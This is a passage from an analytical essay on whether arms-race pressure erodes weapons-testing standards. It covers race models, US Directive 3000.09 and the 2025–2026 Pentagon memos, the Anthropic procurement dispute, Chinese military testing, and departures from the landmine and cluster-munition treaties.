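The strongest objection to applying these models to weapons is that they use "capability minus safety", which treats safety as a loss even when it makes a weapon more useful. A drone that crashes or attacks decoys is both less safe and less useful. Horowitz's point that militaries want their systems to work suggests that some of the effort spent on testing also improves performance.

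To include this in the formula, let each unit of safety give back a fraction r of the performance it takes away, so that performance is capability minus (1 − r) times safety. A laggard then gains less performance from each precaution it drops, so it must drop more to close the same gap. The leader can keep its safety as high as min(1, D / ((1 − r)e)). With a lead D of 0.3 and enmity e of 0.9, its safety rises from 0.33 when r is 0 to 0.67 when r is a half, and reaches the maximum of 1 when r is two-thirds. If r is 1 or more, there is no trade-off, and a state that skips tests gets a worse weapon.

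The missile defence system THAAD may be an example of this last case, since its hurried start delayed it by years. A loss-tolerant state that hurried in the same way would gain no advantage that its rivals would need to match.

But a reliable weapon can still be unsafe. A Patriot battery that hits what it aims at can still aim at a friendly aircraft. A drone that attacks every truck it sees may destroy more enemy trucks than one that holds its fire when unsure. For faults like these, r could be close to zero or even negative, because a more careful weapon lets some real targets escape. Competition should therefore weaken the tests that protect bystanders and friendly forces sooner than the tests that ensure the weapon hits its target.

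#### More than one state deploys

In the basic models only the winner deploys, whereas in a war both sides field their weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and is tempted to leave safety to the other. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than in the basic model, unless the maximum of 1 limits the choice. This applies to shared dangers such as accidental escalation, but not to friendly fire, which a rival can't prevent on an army's behalf.

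The models also end with the first disaster, but most weapon failures are smaller, and armies learn from them. A state that fields a faulty drone in March can have a better one by June, partly because of what went wrong. None of the models includes this benefit, so for weapons that developers can fix quickly, they may overstate the danger of early fielding and understate its appeal.

### The harm done by believing in a race

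States act on what they believe about their rivals. In 2021, Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there was no arms race in military AI, but that talk of one could still do harm. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year and sometimes by 20% or 25%. An outside estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better term for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure.

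The formula for unequal tolerance shows how a belief alone could lower safety standards. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity of 0.9, could choose complete safety and still win against a very cautious rival (d = 2). If it wrongly believes that the rival is indifferent to disaster (d = 0), it chooses safety of 0.33, which creates a 67% chance of disaster. Officials who repeat that an enemy doesn't care about losses may lead their own country to adopt the low standards they fear in the enemy.

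Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case of mistaken belief. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

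Yet Scharre's main example of skipped tests involves no rival state. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, killed 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. A casualty-averse democracy can therefore cut testing that protects its own troops just to meet a funding deadline.

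Scharre also doubts that militaries react to accidents as strongly as one might expect. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Senior officials pay attention when several accidents happen close together, but otherwise they treat such deaths as part of preparing for war. If American officials tolerate these losses, the difference between cautious and loss-tolerant states may be smaller among the officials who test weapons than among the people who answer opinion polls.

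He recommends that governments stop talking about an arms race, but Pentagon leaders who say that speed wins have not taken this advice. He also wants governments to show rivals that they take testing seriously, by being more open about their procedures and spending visibly on test facilities. In the model, such signals would help only if they changed the leader's belief about the laggard. A cautious laggard therefore has the most to gain from proving its caution, although it may not want to admit that it is behind.

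## What has happened to American testing rules

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of casualty tolerance from those of wealth, threat and secrecy. Studying one country over time avoids part of that problem. The United States has been rich, democratic and wary of casualties for as long as it has had a policy on autonomous weapons, so any changes in its testing standards probably have another cause.

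### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service in which a person assesses the area and decides to deploy a weapon, which then operates autonomously. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often think it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains.

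The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic developmental and operational testing for every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and allow for an enemy who adapts. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Later changes need enough testing to show that they haven't damaged critical safety features.

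Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the testing is proportionate to the harm a mistaken attack could do. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

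The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, mainly defences that fire at incoming missiles and drones while an operator supervises. It doesn't apply at all to mines or cyber weapons. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the review. The weapon must still be tested, but the three officials don't have to confirm that the testing was good enough.

A prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded. The Pentagon therefore could not avoid the review today by sending an armed demonstration model to war, which is roughly how the Predator entered combat.

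The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and gives the under secretary for research oversight of the minimum thresholds. Officials could therefore raise the failure rate they accept from 1% to 5% without amending the directive.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was shorter, and some of its wording was stricter.

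| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| What testing should achieve | "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed platforms and bases, if they don't target people | Also those protecting deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, if they target only equipment |
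| Waiver for urgent need | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception |

I don't think this amounts to a lower standard. No finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon works, so "sufficient confidence" is the more accurate phrase. The armed services must still conduct legal reviews under another part of the directive. The 2023 version also added requirements, including monitoring after fielding and checks on AI.

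The rule for drones that lose their radio link stayed much the same. Both versions generally require senior approval for a drone that would then choose new targets itself, but neither bans it. This rule matters more since the war in Ukraine, where jamming is the main reason for automating drones, because an army facing jamming wants this design most.

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no programme had met the criteria, or every programme that did had received a waiver. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged engineers from proposing such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official at a January 2023 briefing declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the process.

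Congress has since demanded more information. Basumallik and colleagues list three requirements: a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver within 30 days. The waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reason and expected duration.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version by early December. In July, Noah Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the directive's definitions while keeping their basic structure.

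### The push for speed

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people, and said they would put fewer Americans in the line of fire. Replicator was meant to speed up buying and production, and Hicks left in place the new version of Directive 3000.09, which she had signed that January. The programme delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline instead of thousands. The Pentagon has since moved it to an Army-led task force, according to Federal Budget IQ.

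Drone boats were among the machines the Pentagon wanted in large numbers, and some of their trials led to accidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain, who survived, into the water. These accidents are an argument for trials, since the same faults would have been more dangerous beside a warship in combat. They also show that testing an uncrewed weapon can put people at risk.

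#### The test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged the Predator unfit in 2001. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons worked. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and reports on the results.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called some of its work redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee important programmes. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

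These cuts affect Directive 3000.09 without changing its text. The test office decides what data the services must collect after a weapon's first operational test, and which later changes need more testing. If a weapon's software changes every month, the office has to make these decisions often. With half the staff, it will have to examine fewer changes or spend less time on each.

#### The January 2026 memo

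Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 went further. It contains the line about "imperfect alignment" quoted at the start, and says that in military AI "speed wins". Hegseth told the department to weigh risks as if it were at war. He listed testing and certification as obstacles to rapid fielding, along with contracting rules and security approvals, and set up a team that can waive requirements not in statute.

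The directive is also Pentagon policy rather than statute. It allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review, and it is unclear whose power would prevail if the new team wanted to waive part of the directive. A separate law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production, and the team can't waive that. But a drone that costs a few thousand dollars seldom belongs to a major programme, so the legal protection is weakest for the weapons the Pentagon most wants to buy in bulk.

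The memo also set a goal of putting the newest commercial AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. By the rule of three, testers would need about 100 error-free trials a day for the whole month to show that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in a thousand. Most of these models will write reports or sort intelligence, where an occasional error matters less, but a month is very short for testing any that select targets.

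Congress has been working to a slower timetable. The defence act for 2026 sets a deadline of June 2027 for a standard framework to assess the Pentagon's AI models, and of January 2028 for assessments of major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that the definition of a major system excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year. It could therefore exclude a targeting system used by a few specialists.

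Later orders continued the push. In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November he issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

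### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also called for contracts that let the Pentagon use commercial AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic was already a military supplier. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and on the first day of the war with Iran. In late February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, and that supplying them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He offered to work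 with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

The government responded by blacklisting Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*), and the company went to court. The presidential memo of June 2026 then told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz report that many people see this provision as a response to the dispute. The memo also told agencies to make sure no company could disable a model the troops depend on.

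Both sides appealed to soldiers' safety. Anthropic feared that an unreliable model would kill soldiers, while the White House worried that a supplier might withdraw a model they needed. The White House prefaced the ban on disabling models with the words "To protect American warfighters". The government also argued on constitutional grounds that elected leaders and their commanders, not a private company, should decide how to use lawful weapons.

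Amodei gave no failure rates, and whether a model is reliable enough depends on its task. A drone that keeps its aim on a tank uses a small image tracker and does not need a general-purpose model like Claude. Such a model is more likely to help with choosing targets or coordinating many drones, the tasks for which testers have the fewest established methods. His argument is therefore strongest for weapons that perform those tasks and has little bearing on most of the drones now flying in Ukraine.

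The dispute also shows that a supplier's private standard is a weak safeguard, because it works only until the buyer finds a less restrictive supplier. The January memo encouraged the Pentagon to look for one.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic weapons across the armed forces. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would combine buying weapons with using them, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could revise the weapons quickly.

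This resembles the way Brave1 and Ukrainian brigades develop drones. The weakness is that the organisation eager to have a weapon would also do much of the evaluation. An independent test office could compensate for that, but the Pentagon proposed shrinking its own in the same year it proposed the command.

The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. Under a memo of 30 November, officials were to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The mission statement in the memo refers to cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", but not to saving soldiers' lives.

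### The Senate committee's proposal

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The test office would be responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions.

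The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. According to its summary, it would also permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Senators had therefore proposed something like Hegseth's new command more than three months before he announced it.

Most of the autonomy rules came from a bill by Reed and fellow Democrat Chris Coons, and from parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted them, and the whole bill passed the committee by 18 votes to 9. Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, voted against it for other reasons, including its $1.15 trillion cost. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer note that his provision would effectively override the president's order to update the directive if it blocked the removal of humans from decisions to kill.

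The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be the most useful part of its proposal. In the earlier example of a drone that attacks friendly troops on one flight in a thousand, a single brigade had only a 26% chance of seeing such an attack. With ten such brigades, there is a 95% chance that at least one will see an attack, but they will recognise the pattern only if they report to the same place. A legal duty to report would also give units a reason to record their mistakes, which Ukraine's points for hits do not.

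The proposal had not become law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that in mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the final act.

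The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text prepared for the House in December, has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, on regional test hubs, and on an alternative testing route for some programmes. Another section would stop trainee pilots from flying the new T-7 jet until it has had further tests and corrections, which shows that Congress is willing to make the armed forces wait when a fault could kill young Americans in the cockpit.

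### What speed saves and what it risks

The strongest argument for Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons is that slow approval can get soldiers killed. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Troops in range of such attacks need better defences at once, and a defence that stops only half the drones is far better than none.

The danger that delays pose to soldiers is a weaker argument against the senior review. Supervised defences of bases and crewed ships are already exempt if they fire only at equipment. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can grant a waiver when the need is urgent. The delays that endanger soldiers at a base must therefore come mostly from ordinary purchasing, production and testing, so relaxing the review for weapons that search for targets on their own would do little to protect them.

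Machines fielded early can also save lives in ways nobody planned. Defense One reported that in June 2026 a Navy drone boat rescued the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea, apparently the first rescue of its kind. This was less than a year after the reports of collisions in trials.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made one of the fullest cases against haste in a 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The paper is about risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society will accept from a technology. Engineers and regulators developed such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and defence and other safety-critical systems have had to meet similar ones since. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced these established methods with vaguer ones and used talk of an arms race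 to justify accepting more risk.

They predict a race to the bottom that would harm the United States itself, because its forces would depend on systems that are easier to attack and more likely to fail. They want AI models to meet the same standards as other military equipment, and they want the public to have a say in how much risk to human life is acceptable.

Khlaaf and West are right that Directive 3000.09 leaves "acceptable levels" undefined, but their argument is less convincing as a general rule. A threshold designed for a nuclear plant would keep almost any new weapon out of a war, including weapons that would reduce deaths overall. The relevant comparison for a drone is with the soldier or crewed aircraft that would otherwise do the job. Khlaaf and West are also writing about general-purpose AI models, which are harder to predict than a simple guidance system.

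A strike in the Iran war shows another danger of speed. A missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Some people suspected Claude, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven, the Pentagon's system for identifying targets, and on the officials behind it. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but nobody had updated the database. Maven helps people choose targets and is not an autonomous weapon. But a trial of the missile alone would never have found the fault, which lay in old data and in a process too fast for anyone to check that data.

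### Which cause fits the record

Officials have given different reasons for different decisions.

| Decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|
| Replicator, August 2023 | China's larger forces; fewer Americans in the line of fire |
| Cuts to the test office, May 2025 | Redundant work; cost |
| AI strategy memo, January 2026 | A race in military AI that the fastest will win |
| Presidential memo, June 2026 | Keeping ahead of rivals; protecting troops and civilians; earlier bureaucracy |
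| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Ukraine's speed of adaptation |

The documents often mention rivals, but mostly because of how many weapons they have or how fast they develop them. The presidential memo comes closest to a claim about rivals' standards, stating that competitors have deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It cites no evidence and doesn't mention their testing, and a country could test a weapon thoroughly and still let it operate with little oversight. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes an argument about threats and delay, referring to "increasingly aligned adversaries" and slow American procurement.

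American officials may have secret intelligence on Russian or Chinese testing, but they have not shown publicly that these rivals test less, let alone that tolerance for losses is the reason. The American record is therefore poor evidence for the particular chain of causes in the common claim. Competition could still be a cause, because fear of a rival can lower standards even when the fear is mistaken, as the race models show.

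Sparing soldiers was part of the case for Replicator and for the presidential memo. There is little sign of that motive in the decision to cut the test office, which was about cost. Losses in the Iran war cannot explain the cuts to the office or the January memo, because both came before the war began.

Domestic politics fits the timing better. The Biden administration faced the same main rival and wanted thousands of autonomous systems quickly, but it kept the test office and strengthened parts of the directive. The sharpest changes came after Trump returned to office in 2025, and his memo blames "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations. By then, the war in Ukraine had also shown how quickly drones were changing, so politics may not be the whole explanation. Republicans on the Senate committee also accepted the proposed rules, so the division doesn't simply follow party lines.

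Defence technology companies have access to the people making these decisions. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, was a guest at Hegseth's September speech, and Hegseth named Luckey and Elon Musk among the directors of a separate project on the future of warfare. Companies like theirs stand to gain from faster purchases, but their access doesn't show that they caused the cuts to testing. Anthropic, another supplier, asked for more caution and lost its government business.

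The law on waiver notices could eventually provide better evidence. If the deputy secretary waives the review for weapons that protect troops under attack, the stated reasons should show that. Repeated waivers justified by Chinese production or a delivery deadline would suggest a different cause.

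## Whether other states' standards and international rules have held

American officials cite China more often than any other rival when they argue for speed. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes no results from weapons tests. But Chinese officers and engineers write about testing, and many of them think it is poor.

### Chinese complaints about testing

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. They complained that China lacked standards for testing AI weapons, that trials were expensive and could be dangerous, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter, a problem American testers also face.

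The Chinese authors also warned that untrustworthy AI could attack friendly forces, kill civilians or start a war, and that soldiers might refuse to use it. These warnings suggest that they took the consequences of failure seriously. Bresnick notes that they were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to exaggerate their caution for foreigners. However, many had no access to secret programmes, censors may have removed harsher criticism, and the articles are now at least four years old.

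*Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes an April 2026 report in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, about a deputy brigade commander who was testing uncrewed mine-clearing equipment. The manufacturer had expected flat ground, but the officer used a range full of trenches and barbed wire. When the trial went badly, a company technician quietly asked him to "ease up". The officer thought that passing bad equipment could lose a battle and "endanger the lives of officers and soldiers".

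PLA Daily printed this as a lesson in good conduct, so it does not show how most officers behave. The same article mentioned others disciplined for lavish meals with factory staff and for ignoring substandard equipment. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run military procurement, for taking bribes. A bribed inspector will pass a faulty robot however much the leadership worries about casualties, so corruption can produce weak testing without any tolerance for losses.

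Fear can have the same effect. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily for the Chinese term for data fabrication and found it six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Military regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers could push units to report what their superiors want to hear, and that AI systems using those reports would then rely on false information. Target-recognition software is less exposed because it learns mostly from sensor data, but a frightened tester can falsify its trial results as easily as any other report.

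PLA Daily warned in May that soldiers in some units also had little trust in their new systems and coordinated badly with them, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026). The Takshashila Institution's *Interest Groups as Iterative Units* reports that in June PLA Daily called for problems found in training to reach developers promptly.

### What China buys and what it promises

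Procurement records show that China's military is in a hurry to experiment with AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

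Three months is a short time to build and test anything, but these were probably prototypes, which the PLA can buy without fielding. The dataset contains no major weapons, and the study excludes most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, so the study can't show how long the PLA tests an attack drone before issuing it.

The PLA sometimes asks for very high reliability, as in its requests for surveillance cameras that would make a wrong capture less than once in 10 million. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 million error-free trials to confirm that rate. Recorded video might provide that many trials for a camera, but no test range could provide them for a weapon. The figure's inclusion in a tender also doesn't prove that anyone tested whether the cameras met it.

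Some evidence suggests that China has a greater appetite for risk. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* points to PLA-linked research on lethal drone swarms that would fight in cities, perhaps in Taiwan, with minimal human oversight. Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, reports that PLA Daily urged faster integration of AI after watching the American and Israeli campaign. Chinese state television, like Western governments, presents robots as a way to protect soldiers. CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026) shows drones and robots leading an assault, "reducing risks to soldiers".

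In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was criticising the United States at the time, so the statement is weak evidence of China's own commitment. Lim found that the number of PLA Daily articles insisting on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so about two-thirds of the increase would be expected from the extra coverage alone.

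China's position at the United Nations is also permissive. In a 2022 paper, China described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started and that can learn beyond what humans expect. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not fit that description.

The public record suggests that China has weak testing institutions and a good deal of worry about them. It contains no sign that Chinese officials accept unreliable machines because they are willing to lose soldiers. China is at peace, so any haste more likely comes from a wish to catch up. In the race formula, the trailing state's attitude limits how careful the leading state can be. The experts Bresnick read mostly thought China was behind, and they feared failures. If Chinese leaders share that fear, the United States has more room for caution than Hegseth assumed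 in his memo.

### Britain and Germany

Britain has the more detailed public rules. In 2022 it said it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, JSP 936, sets out how project teams must make AI dependable. Teams must plan testing and assurance for the system's whole life, and each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its AI. Like the American directive, JSP 936 sets no general maximum failure rate, so its strictness depends on the people applying it.

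Since then, Britain has been under pressure to buy faster. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for contracts to be signed within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades, and three months for rapid purchases of commercial technology. These deadlines apply to contracts rather than trials, and the review left JSP 936 in place, but a team that signs within three months will have had little time to learn about what it is buying.

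In wartime, Britain has long applied looser standards than its written rules require. In 2005 the army ordered a surveillance drone called Watchkeeper, which it expected to have by 2010. Technical problems and the long process of proving it safe to fly delayed the military regulator's approval until 2014, when British combat in Afghanistan was nearly over. From 2007 the army leased the Israeli Hermes 450, from which Watchkeeper was derived, under an urgent procurement. The peacetime standard stayed in place because the army could bypass it in this way.

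Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control, a position written into its coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021. A 2016 service regulation requires a legal review of new weapons. Germany publishes less than Britain about how it tests military AI, but it has given up a drone over a safety rule. In 2013 it cancelled the Euro Hawk, a large surveillance drone, after spending more than €500 million, largely because certifying it to fly in European airspace would have cost hundreds of millions more. The rule protected German civilians, whom Sauer and Schörnig put at the top of a democracy's ranking.

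German procurement has since sped up. In July 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to accelerate military purchases, mainly by loosening the rules on tenders. That October the Financial Times reported that attack drones made by Stark, a German start-up, had missed their targets in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Berlin was already planning to buy such drones from Stark and two other companies. The trials found the problem before any soldier depended on the drone. It is unclear whether the result could still stop a purchase that ministers wanted, and the German and American cases look similar in this respect.

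Neither country seems to have formally lowered its testing requirements in 2025 or 2026. Their officials attributed the hurry to the threat from Russia and the lessons of Ukraine. They did not argue that Russia's willingness to lose soldiers meant they had to test less.

### Leaving the bans on mines and cluster munitions

States have openly dropped a humanitarian rule because of Russia, but the rule was a ban on a type of weapon. The 1997 landmine convention forbids its members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. The 2008 cluster munitions convention does the same for weapons that scatter small bomblets, many of which don't explode on landing and can kill civilians later. Russia never joined either convention.

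Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government argued that Russia used these weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not safely give up an effective way of stopping an invasion. Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland had never joined, so Lithuania was also bound by a rule that its NATO neighbours were not. All five countries later left the landmine convention.

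| State | Joined the landmine convention | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 2025 | February 2026 |

In a joint statement in March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces to have more freedom in choosing weapons, and promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finnish leaders called Russia a long-term danger to Europe but said Finland faced no immediate military threat.

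Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the mine-ban convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that the convention's stigma against mines was worth preserving. About 160 other states remained, including Britain, Germany and France. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership. The suspension is legally doubtful because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

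These departures are the closest thing on record to a cautious state giving up a standard because its rival has none. But Russia was already outside the convention when all five states joined, and its lower standard did not change in the 12 to 22 years they stayed. They left after Russia invaded Ukraine on a vast scale and its neighbours began to think they might be next. A rival's low standard seems to do little harm to a cautious state's rules until the state also comes to fear the rival. Even then, the ministers talked about Russia's threat and weapons, not about how many of its own men Russia was prepared to lose.

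#### A ban and a testing standard

A testing standard delays a weapon until somebody has shown that it works, whereas a ban withholds it permanently. In the earlier example, three months of extra trials led to the deaths of 60 soldiers. A ban on the drone would lead to another 60 deaths every three months for as long as the war lasted. An army under threat therefore has a stronger reason to abandon a ban than to abandon a testing standard. It may also get a much worse weapon if it skips the tests.

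A state that leaves the landmine convention must give six months' notice and explain its reasons to every other member, and the governments that have left also had to win votes in parliament. A ministry, however, can relax a weapons test quickly and without telling anyone. Departures from the bans are therefore easy to count, while just as many relaxed tests might never become public.

One treaty on mines, a 1996 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, does contain a testing standard. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, at most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must also disarm them, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 mines without a failure to confirm the second figure, which is feasible because the mines lie still in a field. The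 five departing states remain bound by this protocol, and Russia is also a member. But no inspectors check the mines, so membership is little evidence that the mines are reliable.

The United States tried a numerical standard for cluster munitions instead of a ban. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it postponed the rule indefinitely because it did not have enough replacements, not because of evidence about a rival's standards. A deputy defence secretary did this with a memo, so the standard was easier to abandon than the cluster munitions treaty, which Lithuania had to leave publicly.

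### Locks on nuclear weapons

Some safety measures survived the Cold War, a far more dangerous rivalry. In the 1950s the United States began keeping nuclear weapons at its NATO allies' bases. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 were alarmed to find allied aircraft armed with American bombs and, in one case, guarded mainly by a lone American sentry with a rifle. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks fitted to the weapons in Europe. These locks, known as permissive action links, prevented anyone from setting off a weapon without the right code.

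Some officers objected that a lock might jam or delay firing in a war. The lock stayed because it benefited the president whatever the Soviet Union did. A bomb fired by a rebellious officer or stolen by an ally's troops would have been a catastrophe. In the terms of the race models, most of the harm would have fallen on the United States itself, and the lock barely reduced the weapon's performance. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to copy the idea, and a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described it publicly in December 1962.

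An order to fit locks did not guarantee that they worked as intended. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. Britain, facing the same enemy, protected its air-dropped bombs with little more than a simple key until it retired them in 1998.

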